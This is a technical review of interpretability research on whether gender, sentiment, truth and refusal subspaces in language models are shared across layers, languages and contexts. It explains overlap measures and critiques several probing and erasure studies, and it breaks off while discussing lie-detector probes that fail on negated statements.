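# Evidence on whether multi-dimensional concept subspaces are shared across layers and contexts in language models

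## What it means for a concept subspace to be shared, and how overlap is measured

A concept subspace is a small set of directions in a language model's internal state that carries information about one concept, such as whether a statement is true or whether the model is about to refuse a request. Much work in interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, relies on the hope that this subspace stays the same across layers and contexts. If truth occupied the same two or three directions whatever the subject, a lie detector fitted on statements about cities would also work on statements about medicine. If refusal always occupied the same directions, a single edit would control it everywhere. The published evidence is mixed, but some of the disagreement is only apparent, because researchers use "shared" to describe different findings and measure it on different scales.

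### Activations, layers and directions

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, that is, a list of d numbers. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, d is 4,096. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in that model. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token's vector by itself. Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes a new one and adds it:

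h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + a_ℓ + m_ℓ

Here a_ℓ and m_ℓ are the contributions of the attention block and the MLP at layer ℓ. The running sum h is the residual stream. An activation is the value of h at one layer and one token position in one text.

Every layer reads from and adds to a vector in the same d-dimensional space, so it makes sense to ask whether a direction found at layer 10 also appears at layer 20. A component that layer 10 writes stays in the sum until a later layer writes something that cancels it. The architecture therefore allows subspaces to be stable across layers, but it doesn't guarantee that directions keep their meaning. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains why. A late activation is the sum of everything the earlier layers contributed, but each contribution depends nonlinearly on the preceding ones, through the MLP and the normalisation steps. If we add a vector v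 at layer 10, the activation at layer 20 shifts by v plus all the changes that v caused in between.

To find a direction for a concept, researchers run the model on labelled examples, such as true and false statements, record the activations at one layer (often at the last token), and look for a direction that separates the two classes. The simplest method is the difference in means, which subtracts the average activation of one class from that of the other. The main alternative is to train a probe, a linear classifier that predicts the label from w·h + b, where h is the activation and w is the learned direction. Even within one context, the direction found depends somewhat on the method, because a fitted probe can improve its accuracy by tilting away from directions in which both classes vary a lot, while the difference in means depends only on the class averages.

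### Why a concept may need several dimensions

Representing the days of the week as a cycle takes two dimensions, because a line would put Sunday and Monday at opposite ends instead of next to each other. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found circular representations of days and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They also proposed a test for whether a feature is irreducibly multi-dimensional. A feature passes if no rotation and shift of its coordinates can split it into two parts that vary independently, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude would fail the first condition, since they are plausibly two separate one-dimensional features. Dog breeds, with one axis for each breed, would fail the second.

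Truth and refusal have no such obvious geometry. They usually need several dimensions because the examples differ and one direction does not cover them all. Suppose that truth lies along a direction e1 in statements about cities and along a perpendicular direction e2 in statements about chemistry. If the two sets are pooled, the best-fitting plane is span(e1, e2), which contains the concept in both topics even though the topics share no direction. Showing that a subspace is shared therefore requires fitting a separate subspace in each context and comparing them, or fitting a subspace in one context and testing it on another.

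One way to estimate a subspace is to take principal components of class differences. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, write matched pairs of prompts, one that elicits a behaviour and one that suppresses it, and subtract the second activation from the first. They stack the differences as the rows of a matrix, centre the rows by subtracting the average difference, and keep the two directions along which the rows vary most. For matched pairs, the average difference equals the difference in means, so the components describe how the pairs vary around it. If every pair differed by the same vector, the centred matrix would contain only zeros and there would be no subspace to find. Without centring, the difference in means tends to dominate the first component. The principal components reported for a concept can therefore be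 rather different objects in different studies, depending on whether the rows were centred.

Another way is to fit several probes and take the span of their directions. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, study how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. They fit one probe to the sine of a number's position on a circle and another to the cosine, and the two probe directions span the plane of the circle.

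The same work also uses a third method, distributed alignment search, which trains a subspace on its effect on the output. It starts from a matrix R with k orthonormal columns (perpendicular and of length one) and a pair of prompts, an original with activation h_o and a counterfactual with activation h_c. It then swaps in only the part of the activation that lies within the span of R:

h = h_o + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀh_o)

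An optimiser adjusts R until the model answers as though the concept's value had come from the counterfactual prompt. For example, swapping October from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should yield December. With an eight-dimensional subspace, swapping the input month worked in 93% of held-out pairs. A circle needs only two dimensions, so this subspace may hold much more than the circle. Feucht and colleagues report that the best rank (number of dimensions) was usually the largest they tried, so a concept's measured dimensionality depends partly on the researcher's choice of ranks to test.

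### Principal angles and subspace overlap

The overlap between two single directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they are parallel and 0 if they are perpendicular. Comparing two planes takes two angles, and comparing two k-dimensional subspaces takes k, called the principal angles. The first, θ₁, is the smallest angle between a vector in one subspace and a vector in the other. The second, θ₂, is the smallest angle between vectors perpendicular to those already chosen from the same subspace, and so on until there are k angles.

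The principal angles can be computed without a search. If the columns of U and V are orthonormal bases of the two subspaces, the cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of the small k × k matrix UᵀV. Björck and Golub turned this result into a standard numerical method in 1973. It holds because unit vectors in the two subspaces have the form Ua and Vb, where a and b are also unit vectors, so the cosine of the angle between them is aᵀ(UᵀV)b. The largest value of this expression is, by definition, the largest singular value of UᵀV, and requiring each later pair of vectors to be perpendicular to the earlier ones gives the remaining singular values in order. The choice of orthonormal basis doesn't affect the result, because changing it only multiplies U or V on the right by an orthogonal matrix, which leaves the singular values unchanged.

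Subspace overlap boils the list down to one number, the mean squared cosine:

overlap = (cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θ_k)/k = ‖UᵀV‖²_F/k

Here ‖·‖²_F is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. Identical subspaces score 1 and orthogonal ones score 0. The score is the average share of squared length that a random unit vector from one subspace keeps when projected onto the other.

*Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives a small example. Let e1, e2 and e3 be perpendicular unit vectors. One plane is span(e1, e2), and the other is span(e1, cos 60° e2 + sin 60° e3). Both contain e1, and the second is tilted 60° from the first around it. The matrix UᵀV has 1 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the cosines are 1 and 0.5. Their mean is 0.75, and the overlap is (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625. Reporting only the smallest angle, 0°, would suggest perfect sharing, although the planes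 have just one line in common.

Researchers use all of these summaries. Feucht and colleagues average the cosines, and Sharma and colleagues average the squared cosines. Park, Lee and Shim (2026) average the angles in *Keep It CALM*, a study of the text encoders in image generators. For the two planes above, these methods give 0.75, 0.625 and 30° respectively. When the subspaces have different ranks, papers also differ in how they normalize the score. In *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), a score of 1 means that the larger subspace contains the smaller, so a line inside a plane scores 1. In *Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA*, Fang, Tzou and colleagues (2026) instead divide the sum of the squared cosines by √(k₁k₂), where k₁ and k₂ are the ranks, so the same line scores 0.71.

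### What random subspaces score

An overlap is hard to interpret without knowing the value expected for two unrelated subspaces, which is k/d for random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space. The squared coordinates of a random unit vector in d dimensions sum to 1, so by symmetry each has an expected value of 1/d. The vector's projection onto a given k-dimensional subspace therefore has an expected squared length of k/d. Each column of V contributes this amount in expectation to ‖UᵀV‖²_F, and averaging over the k columns gives an expected overlap of k/d.

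The expected overlap between two random planes in 4,096 dimensions is 2/4,096, or about 0.0005. For two random directions, the expected squared cosine is 1/4,096, so a typical cosine is about 1/64, or 0.016. A cosine of 0.2 between two truth directions is small, but it is more than ten times what chance would produce.

The overlap expected by chance depends on the dimension of the full space as well as the rank of the subspaces. In three dimensions, any two planes through the origin share a line, and two random planes have an expected overlap of 2/3. The planes in the worked example have an overlap of 0.625, slightly below chance. In 4,096 dimensions, the same overlap would be 1,280 times the chance level. The baseline also depends on the measure used. For two random subspaces of rank 16 in 4,096 dimensions, the expected overlap is 0.004 but the mean cosine is roughly 0.05, so each measure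 has to be compared with its own baseline.

The overlap between concept subspaces can easily exceed the random value. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, contrasted reckless with cautious speakers in four unrelated subject areas, using a model with a 5,120-dimensional residual stream. The rank-4 subspaces had a mean overlap of 0.513 between areas, 657 times the random value of k/d = 4/5,120 = 0.00078. But subspaces for writing style, built in the same way, overlapped even more, at 0.801. In the 3-billion-parameter model that Fang and colleagues examined, the spread of the activations falls by several orders of magnitude within the first few hundred directions, so even unrelated subspaces estimated from activations tend to overlap more than k/d predicts. Later studies therefore add shuffled and matched controls. Sampling noise lowers the measured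 overlap, so even two estimates of the same subspace overlap by less than 1.

### Four claims under one word

When a paper reports that two contexts share a concept subspace, it may be making any of four claims.

A concept subspace can be shared between two contexts in four senses. It may have the same span, meaning that both contexts use the same directions in activation space and the overlap is high. It may have the same shape, meaning that the distances between the concept's items are the same, though possibly along different directions. A probe may also transfer between the contexts. To test this, researchers fit a probe in one context, freeze it, and use it to score examples from the other. They usually measure its performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). Finally, intervening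 on the subspace may have the same effect, meaning that changing the activations within it alters the model's output in the same way in both contexts.

Erasure tests whether a subspace contains all the information about a concept. It replaces h with (I − UUᵀ)h, which deletes the part of the activation that lies in the subspace, and then checks whether a newly fitted probe can still find the concept. Unlike transfer, erasure doesn't require one particular direction to keep its meaning, so the model can arrange the information within the subspace in any way.

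An example with four seasons on a circle is enough to distinguish most of these. In the first context, spring is at e1, summer at e2, autumn at −e1 and winter at −e2, and a "spring probe" scores each activation by its coordinate along e1. We can then vary the second context.

| Placement in the second context | Overlap | Same shape | AUROC of the spring probe | Readable after erasing the first plane |
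|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same plane, circle turned by 90° | 1 | yes | 0.5 | nothing |
| Same plane, summer and autumn swapped | 1 | no | 1 | nothing |
| New plane, span(e3, e4) | 0 | yes | 0.5 | all four seasons |
| span(e1, e3), with e3 in place of e2 | 0.5 | yes | 1 | summer and winter |

Rotating the circle leaves the overlap perfect, but the probe fails because winter now sits where spring used to be. In the last row, the probe works perfectly even though the overlap falls by half, because the one direction it uses is preserved. A probe for summer would fail completely there, so a transfer result holds for the label tested and may not extend to the whole subspace.

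Something much like the turned circle happens in trained networks. In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2026) taught a one-layer transformer addition modulo 113 (sums wrap round to 0 after 112) in two artificial languages with no tokens in common. The model represented the two languages' answers in closely overlapping subspaces of rank 8, yet the vectors for the same number in the two languages had an average cosine of only 0.015. Addition alone doesn't determine which tokens correspond, because the tokens of one language can be renumbered in 12,656 ways, including the trivial one that changes nothing, with every equation remaining true. When the researchers added a second task, picking the larger of two numbers, only the trivial renumbering survived, and the cosine rose to 0.843. Properties that a model learned in one language then carried over to the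 other where the answers were aligned, and far less well where they were not. This is a toy model with a 128-dimensional residual stream, and natural languages constrain each other in many more ways than modular addition does. Still, the result makes it hard to treat high overlap as evidence of transfer.

In Llama-3.1-8B, problems about months and plain addition share directions at layer 18 that affect the output in both tasks, although the months form no circle there. Feucht and colleagues recover the expected circle at the token that names the month. At layer 18 and the final token, where the model combines the month with the number of months to add, they find no circle of twelve, and none appears reliably until layers 22 to 25. The subspace at layer 18 carries an ordinary sum. When they took the activation for "six months after August" and swapped its part within the relevant subspaces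 into a plain addition prompt, the model tended to output 14, since August is the eighth month. Across the months prompts this worked in over 60% of cases, counting answers like 114 in place of 14, and the model never produced the name of a month. Probes fitted on addition also steered the answers about months, but only when the researchers amplified the signal tenfold. Engels and colleagues had concluded from interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B that models compute with such circles. The later experiments count against that conclusion for Llama-3.1-8B.

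Overlap is also an unreliable guide to the effects of interventions. Sharma and colleagues projected out the subspace for one kind of refusal and measured how much the model's preference for refusing over complying changed on prompts of another kind. Pairs with more overlap tended to affect each other more, but some high-overlap pairs barely interacted and some low-overlap pairs interacted strongly. The design may explain part of this, because they computed the overlaps after removing the directions most tied to the decision itself but intervened on subspaces that still contained them. The design cannot explain the asymmetry they found, in which removing subspace A greatly changed behaviour B but removing subspace B hardly changed behaviour A. No score based on principal angles could have predicted this asymmetry, because swapping the two subspaces transposes UᵀV, which leaves its singular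 values unchanged.

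## Gender and sentiment subspaces, 2020–2026

Gender is a convenient concept for testing whether a subspace is shared, since many words come in pairs that differ mainly in gender. In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues found a gender direction in static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. They subtracted the vectors of paired words such as "she" and "he" and took the main principal component of the differences. A transformer gives a word a different vector in every sentence and at every layer, so applying the method to transformers required testing whether the direction was the same across sentences and layers.

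### Gender across the layers of BERT

BERT, which Google released in 2018, processes a whole text at once and produces a vector for each token, instead of writing text from left to right. Its base version has 12 layers and 768-dimensional vectors. In *Investigating Gender Bias in BERT*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and Poria (2021) hypothesised that each layer has a low-dimensional gender subspace that doesn't depend on context. They wrote two sentences that were identical except for 11 gendered word pairs, such as queen and king, ran both through BERT, and subtracted the vectors at matching positions. The subtraction should cancel what the sentences share, such as word order. They then computed the principal components of these differences separately for each layer, including the input embeddings, which they number as layer 0.

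To check that a component tracks gender, they projected other words onto it, chose the cut-off that best separated 222 feminine from 222 masculine words, and applied that cut-off to 999 new words. Always answering "masculine" would be right for 60% of the new words. The first component separated the genders well at every layer, and in the middle layers the second did about as well.

To test whether gender needs two dimensions, Bhardwaj and colleagues measured cosine similarity between individual components from different layers. The first component of layer 0 was highly similar to the first component of each later layer. In the middle layers, where the second component separated the genders well, layer 0's first component also became more similar to that second component. They concluded that the second component mostly repeats information already present in layer 0, and that one direction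 per layer is enough.

The cosines fit the opposite conclusion, that gender had spread over a plane, at least as well. If it had, we would expect a second component that separates the genders and overlaps with the original layer-0 direction. Because a layer's two components are perpendicular, the share of the layer-0 direction that lies in their plane is the sum of its squared cosines with them. If both cosines were 0.7, the plane would hold 98% of the layer-0 direction, but the first component alone would hold only 49%, so discarding the second would lose about half of that direction. About half of the second component's own squared length would also lie outside the layer-0 direction, where it could carry gender information that arose later.

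The high cosines between first components are also hard to interpret because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so any difference between two input words should persist to some degree, whether or not it concerns gender. Bhardwaj and colleagues could have measured this effect by repeating the analysis with, say, singular and plural nouns, but did not. Their only baseline is a footnote noting that random vectors in high dimensions are almost perpendicular. They also used a single pair of sentences, so they left the hypothesis that the subspace is independent of context largely untested.

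Bhardwaj and colleagues tested where the similarity between layers came from. They removed the first component at layer 0, passed the altered vectors to layer 1, found and removed a new first component there, and continued up to layer 12. The new components had much lower cosines with the layer-0 direction, which suggests that the similarity in the unaltered model came largely from the embeddings. The removal also reduced bias in small networks trained on BERT's vectors to predict the emotional intensity of tweets. With final-layer vectors, the average gap between predictions of joy for female and male versions of a sentence fell by 64%, while the correlation with the reference scores fell only from 0.666 to 0.660. For anger, however, one of the two gaps they measured grew. These results are weak support for a one-dimensional gender subspace, because the procedure removes thirteen directions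 in all, one at each layer, and most of them differ from the first.

### Gender across languages

Gonen, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022), in *Analyzing Gender Representation in Multilingual Models*, varied the language instead of the layer. They used multilingual BERT and about 256,000 short online biographies in English, 43,000 in French and 47,000 in Spanish. The biographies are not translations of one another. Automatic rules labelled each person as a woman or a man based on names and pronouns. The researchers averaged the last-layer vectors of all the tokens in each biography, so their results don't cover earlier layers.

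The researchers first trained a logistic regression classifier, a standard linear probe, to predict gender in one language and applied it unchanged to the others. It scored at most 2.9 percentage points lower than a probe trained on the target language. By this test, gender looks almost fully shared across languages.

For erasure they turned to iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel and colleagues had introduced in 2020 and which other researchers later applied to truth. The method is based on the observation that removing one probe's direction seldom removes a concept, because a new probe can usually find it again along another direction. It therefore repeats the removal:

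1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the activations, and call its direction, scaled to length one, w₁.
2. Delete the component of every activation along w₁, replacing h with h − (w₁·h)w₁. The classifier now has nothing to work with.
3. Train a second classifier on the altered activations. Since they have no component along w₁, its direction w₂ is perpendicular to w₁. Delete that component as well.
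4. Continue until new classifiers do no better than guessing.

The estimated gender subspace is the span of w₁, w₂ and the rest. The vectors perpendicular to all of them form the nullspace that gives the method its name. Projecting new activations onto this nullspace, in any language, erases the gender subspace from them. This protects only against linear classifiers, so a nonlinear classifier may still recover gender.

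Gonen and colleagues ran 100 rounds in each language, using support vector machines (linear classifiers that separate two classes by the widest possible gap). They then erased each language's subspace from the activations of all three languages and tested whether logistic regression could still predict gender. The table shows the results, in per cent correct, beside those for transfer.

| Biographies | Share of larger class | Probe from same language | Probes from other languages | After erasing own subspace | After erasing another language's subspace |
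|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 53.7 | 99.3 | 98.1 (French), 97.3 (Spanish) | 53.7 | 97.6 (French), 98.1 (Spanish) |
| French | 71.5 | 97.5 | 96.0 (English), 94.6 (Spanish) | 71.4 | 95.1 (English), 94.9 (Spanish) |
| Spanish | 72.6 | 86.0 | 84.0 (English), 84.1 (French) | 72.5 | 82.8 (English), 82.6 (French) |

Erasing a language's own subspace reduced accuracy to the share of the larger class, which is the accuracy of always guessing that class. Erasing another language's subspace lowered accuracy by at most 3.1 points from the baselines of those runs, which differ slightly from the probe results in the table. After the successful erasures, a classifier could still predict an English biography's profession with 78.1% accuracy, down from 79.9%, so the activations retained other information. The drop was larger in Spanish, from 57.8% to 51.8%.

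### Why a probe can transfer when erasure fails

Partly overlapping subspaces produce this combination. Let e1, e2 and e3 be perpendicular directions. In English, women are at +2 and men at −2 along e1, with a weaker signal of +1 and −1 along e2. In French, the strong signal is also along e1, but the weaker one is along e3. Every coordinate also has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Suppose the first classifier in each language uses e1 and the second uses the weaker signal. The English gender subspace is then span(e1, e2) and the French one is span(e1, e3), and the overlap between these planes is 0.5.

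The first English classifier works almost without error in French, because the classes lie four standard deviations from the boundary at zero. Erasing the English plane from the French activations removes e1 but leaves e3, which is perpendicular to that plane. A new French probe can use e3, where the classes lie two standard deviations from the boundary, to classify 97.7% of people correctly. Erasing the French plane instead would have reduced the probe to chance accuracy. A classifier can therefore transfer if the two languages share one direction that separates the classes well, but erasure fails if there is another such direction they don't share.

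Gonen and colleagues support their explanation by comparing the classifiers from successive rounds. The first English and first French directions had a cosine of 0.777, the second pair 0.597 and the third pair 0.453. These were the three highest values among the 10,000 pairings of the 100 English and 100 French directions. The average absolute cosine was 0.037, not far above the 0.029 that random directions in 768 dimensions would give. The strongest gender directions are therefore similar in the two languages, and most of the weaker ones seem unrelated.

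The researchers did not report the overlap between the two subspaces, but these figures allow a rough estimate. The overlap is the sum of the 10,000 squared cosines divided by 100. Since an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, the overlap must be at least 100 × 0.037², or 0.137. It would be about 0.2 if the cosines are distributed like random ones. Two random subspaces of rank 100 would have an overlap of 100/768, or 0.130. The overall overlap may therefore not be far above chance, even though the leading directions are strongly aligned, because it is an average over 100 dimensions and only a few of them make transfer work.

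Gonen and colleagues also measured the overlap by projecting the English activations onto the English gender subspace, removing the French subspace from the result, and recording how much variance disappeared. If the activations varied equally in all directions within the English subspace, the fraction lost would equal the subspace overlap. They don't, so the measure gives more weight to directions in which the activations vary more. Removing the French subspace took away more variance than a random projection of the same size, but not all of it. The other language pairs gave similar results.

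The random projection is a valid but weak control, because activations concentrate their variance in relatively few directions and classifiers may tend to use those directions whatever the label. The English gender subspace did contain far more variance than a random subspace of equal rank, which Gonen and colleagues attribute to the prominence of gender in biographies. That may be right, but a subspace fitted to another label in French would have better tested whether the shared part is related to gender.

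The gap between transfer and erasure is also weaker evidence for several gender directions than it looks, because a single direction in each language can produce it. Suppose each language has exactly one gender direction, the cosine between the two is 0.8, and the classes lie four standard deviations from the boundary. The English probe retains 0.8 of that distance in French, or 3.2 standard deviations, which gives 99.9% accuracy. Erasing the English direction from French removes the parallel part of the signal and leaves the perpendicular part, which has 0.6 of the original length because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The classes are still 2.4 standard deviations from the boundary, so a new probe is right 99.2% of the time. Over a wide range of angles, both the cosine and the sine are large enough for easy classification. The measured cosine of 0.777 between the first classifiers would therefore be enough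 to explain most of the table.

Better evidence for language-specific directions comes from testing each round's classifier separately. The first two or three were about equally accurate whether they were trained on the test language or another one. After that, classifiers trained on the test language did clearly better. However, the number of rounds can exceed the number of dimensions that gender occupies. If women's and men's activations differed only in their averages, deleting the difference in means would make the two groups identical in one step. A trained classifier usually points somewhat away from that difference, so part of the signal remains for the next round's classifier to use. Gonen and colleagues also ran all 100 rounds in languages where fewer had been enough, so some of the later directions may fit noise. They gave no reliability ceiling, and the later directions might also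 differ between two halves of the English biographies.

### Gender during training

A language model's subspaces may also change as it learns. Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, trained a Dutch BERT from scratch on 508 books, saving copies during training. For each copy, they took final-layer vectors for words from 60 gendered pairs in their original sentences and fitted a new support vector machine to separate feminine from masculine words. They tested each classifier on held-out words. Accuracy started at about 50% (chance), passed 68% by the end of the second pass through the books, and levelled off just above 92% after about twenty passes.

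The researchers call the results "dynamic gender subspaces", but each one is a single direction. The accuracies show when a linear classifier can detect gender better than chance, but not whether the direction stays the same across checkpoints. A classifier refitted at every checkpoint would score 92% throughout even if the gender direction kept rotating. Testing for stability would require computing the cosine between directions from different checkpoints or applying an early classifier to a later model, and the study's main results include neither.

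Klein and colleagues also report that gender is spread over many dimensions. They trained classifiers on one coordinate of the vectors at a time, and the best coordinate reached 77%, yet removing it left the full classifier above 92%. This doesn't imply that the gender subspace has high rank. Rank is the number of independent directions a concept needs, which doesn't depend on the coordinates the network uses to store its vectors. For example, the direction (1, 1, …, 1)/√768 uses all 768 coordinates equally but is one-dimensional.

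They also applied the direction fitted on words like "man" and "woman" to professions in short sentences such as "The woman is a director". Each sentence's subject states the person's gender, so a direction shared across contexts should also separate the professions by that gender. It classified 82.5% of sentences correctly when the person's gender matched the profession's stereotype, but only 43.7% when it didn't. In sentences about women in stereotypically male jobs, accuracy was 83% if the Dutch noun had a feminine ending and 9% if it did not.

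Klein and colleagues conclude that the model fails to integrate the cue from the subject. However, the model may represent the gender of a noun along one direction and the gender of the person it refers to along another, in which case the original probe would miss the second. A new probe trained on the profession tokens could distinguish between these explanations. The researchers limit their claim to the direction they probed, and for that direction the result is a clear failure of transfer from one kind of word to another.

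### Sentiment as a single direction

Work on sentiment went further in testing whether a direction affects a model's output in new contexts. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, studied GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of models that predict the next token. They generated short film reviews from a template with a slot for an adjective and a slot for a verb, filled both with either positive or negative words, and recorded the residual stream at the adjective. They then estimated a sentiment direction in five ways:

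- the difference in means between positive and negative adjectives
- the line between the centres of two clusters, found by an algorithm (2-means) that doesn't see the labels
- the weights of a logistic regression probe
- the first principal component of the activations
- distributed alignment search with a rank of one, trained to change the model's verdict on the film

In the first layer of GPT2-small, the smallest GPT-2 model, the five sentiment directions had cosine similarities between 0.726 and 0.991 with each other, compared with at most 0.024 with a random direction. Tigges and colleagues interpret the five as noisy estimates of one underlying direction. Their agreement shows that the choice of method matters little, at least in that layer. But all five methods used the same adjectives, so the agreement can't show that sentiment has the same direction in other contexts.

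How widely a direction applies depends on the layer at which it is estimated. In layers 1 to 9 of GPT-2 Small, the two clusters found on training adjectives correctly sorted all the held-out adjectives and all the verbs, though there were only eight verbs and they came from the same template. Accuracy was lower on adverbs in a different template (a traveller walks to a destination in some manner and then feels a certain way), rising from 50% at the input to a peak of 84% in layer 6. In GPT-2 Medium, accuracy on the adverbs stayed near chance through the early layers and reached 95% in layer 11.

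The most demanding test used sentences and phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of real film reviews with human sentiment labels. Tigges and colleagues selected phrases that the model Pythia-1.4B classified correctly and formed 460 pairs, each with one positive and one negative phrase. They ran the model on one phrase, replaced the activation's value along the sentiment direction with the value from the other phrase, and checked whether the model's classification flipped. The table shows how often it did. All the directions come from the toy adjectives, and each figure is for the method's best layer.

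| Fitted on toy adjectives | Toy reviews reversed | Real reviews reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search, rank 1 | 100% | 53.5% |
| Distributed alignment search, rank 2 | 95.5% | 49.0% |
| Distributed alignment search, rank 3 | 95.5% | 39.4% |
| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Difference in means | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| 2-means clusters | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| First principal component | 72.7% | 12.3% |
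| Random direction | 0.0% | 0.6% |

A direction learned from a few dozen adjectives reversed the verdict on more than half of the real reviews, while a random direction had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the adjective examples and the reviews share at least one direction that affects the output. The differences between the methods are harder to explain with a single underlying direction. The direction found by distributed alignment search reversed the verdict on three times as many real reviews as the difference-in-means direction, although the two had a cosine of 0.87 in GPT2-small. The comparison is loose because the models and layers differ, but it seems that two directions a moderate angle apart can have very different effects.

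Allowing two or three dimensions made the transfer to real reviews worse, evidently because the extra dimensions captured features of the template. In a separate experiment on GPT2-small, raising the rank kept improving the fit to the toy reviews but did not improve performance on a different kind of story. These results don't establish that sentiment in real reviews is one-dimensional, because all the subspaces came from the toy adjectives. Every method in the table would have missed a second dimension that matters in real reviews but hardly varies among the adjectives. Finding it would require fitting a subspace to the reviews themselves and comparing it with the one from the adjectives, and Tigges and colleagues report no such comparison.

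"Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models" (2023) tests how much Pythia-2.8B relies on a sentiment direction to classify reviews. On reviews the model had classified correctly, deleting the direction from every token at every layer lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%, where chance is 50%. Deleting random directions changed accuracy by less than one point. Deleting the sentiment direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points. Commas have no sentiment of their own, so the model must be storing a summary of the preceding words there, along the same direction it uses for the words themselves. This is evidence of sharing across token positions, which few of the other gender and sentiment studies tested.

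The same direction can also be used to read sentiment at other layers, at least in part. Using the first-layer direction, negated words such as "doubt" in "don't doubt it" measure as negative in the early layers of GPT2-small and as positive by layer 10. Between 78% and 100% of 27 such cases flipped, depending on the method used to find the direction. The researchers did not report a null for comparison. Their evidence that the direction also works in French consists of coloured text from the opening of a Harry Potter novel, in models that are poor at French.

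These results support a shared sentiment direction, but the study provides almost no evidence about a shared subspace of higher rank. Tigges and colleagues ask whether they found a universal direction or only the main component of several directions that different tasks use. They also mention finding a direction for emotionally charged words, whether positive or negative. If x is that direction and y is the sentiment direction, then x + y stands for positive words and x − y for negative ones. Because x and y span the same plane as x + y and x − y, the geometry does not favour describing the plane as "charged" and "which way" over "positive" and "negative". Whether the plane is the same in other contexts remained untested.

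### Sentiment inside a space of emotions

Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, examined whether a sentiment direction belongs to a larger emotional subspace. They used the 0.5- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, a model family from Alibaba. They averaged the activations for texts labelled with each of eight emotions (joy, love, excitement, gratitude, sadness, anger, fear and disgust), then subtracted from each average the mean of the other seven averages. The eight resulting directions span at most seven dimensions because they sum to zero, so any one of them can be computed from the rest. They sum to zero because each emotion's average enters the sum once with a weight of 1 and seven times with a weight of −1/7.

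The sentiment direction, obtained separately, is the difference in means between positive and negative texts. The texts came from two datasets, one of sentences from film reviews and one of tweets. The paper's measure, coverage, is the share of the direction's squared length that lies within the emotion span. It equals the squared cosine of the angle between the direction and the span, and would be 1 if the span contained the direction.

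| Model and sentiment data | Coverage by emotion span | After removing the main component of neutral text | Random spans of rank 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, film reviews | 49.5% | 50.2% | 0.8% |
| 0.5B, tweets | 59.4% | 66.9% | 1.1% |
| 3B, film reviews | 40.9% | 40.5% | 0.4% |
| 3B, tweets | 57.4% | 62.9% | 0.5% |

Coverage is between about 50 and 140 times the random values, which are close to the theoretical k/d of 7/896 and 7/2,048. However, random spans are a weak baseline here, because a single direction accounts for over 99% of the variance among neutral texts in these models, and averages of almost any texts could differ along it. Khan and colleagues repeated the analysis after removing that direction from the emotion vectors, and coverage stayed the same or rose. The overlap therefore doesn't depend on that direction, though other high-variance directions may still contribute.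 The researchers did not test a span built from eight topics or writing styles, which would show how much of the overlap is specific to emotion.

Some overlap is also expected from the labels, since four of the emotions are pleasant and four are unpleasant. It is more surprising that a third to three fifths of the sentiment direction lies outside the span, though part of this may be sampling noise. Khan and colleagues did not estimate the sentiment direction twice from the same data, so there is no reliability ceiling to compare with. They also did not report the cosine between the directions from film reviews and from tweets, which would have shown directly whether the sentiment direction is stable between the two.

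The most obvious combination of the emotion vectors, pleasant minus unpleasant, had a cosine of only 0.04 to 0.23 with the sentiment direction. Removing the dominant component raised the cosine to between 0.55 and 0.72. The span of the emotion vectors therefore already contained about half of the sentiment direction before the removal, even though the most obvious combination was nearly orthogonal to it.

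Khan and colleagues also deleted the whole emotion span, which lowered accuracy on 600 tweets from about 87% to 78% in both models, so the models kept most of their ability to classify sentiment. Deleting a random span of the same rank lowered accuracy by less than one point, but it also changed the activations much less. When the researchers scaled down the emotion deletion until both changes were equally large, it lowered accuracy by 2.4 points more than the random deletion in the smaller model and 1.1 points more in the larger. For film reviews the difference was between 0.6 and 0.7 points, and none of those results remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

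## The two-dimensional truth subspace, 2023–2024

Truth is harder to isolate than gender or sentiment because the word "not" reverses the truth of a sentence while leaving almost all the other words unchanged. In 2023, early lie detectors that read a model's activations failed on negated sentences. An attempt to explain this failure led to the 2024 claim that models represent truth in a two-dimensional subspace.

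### Probes that failed on the word "not"

Azaria and Mitchell trained small neural networks, or probes, to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's activations. The probes also worked on topics left out of their training, which suggested that the model had a general representation of truth. However, nearly all the statements were affirmative. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) repeated the method with LLaMA 30b, a 60-layer model from Meta, and tested it on negations such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Probes trained on other affirmative topics correctly classified 81% to 83% of affirmative scientific facts, depending on the layer, but only 37% to 41% of the negated ones.

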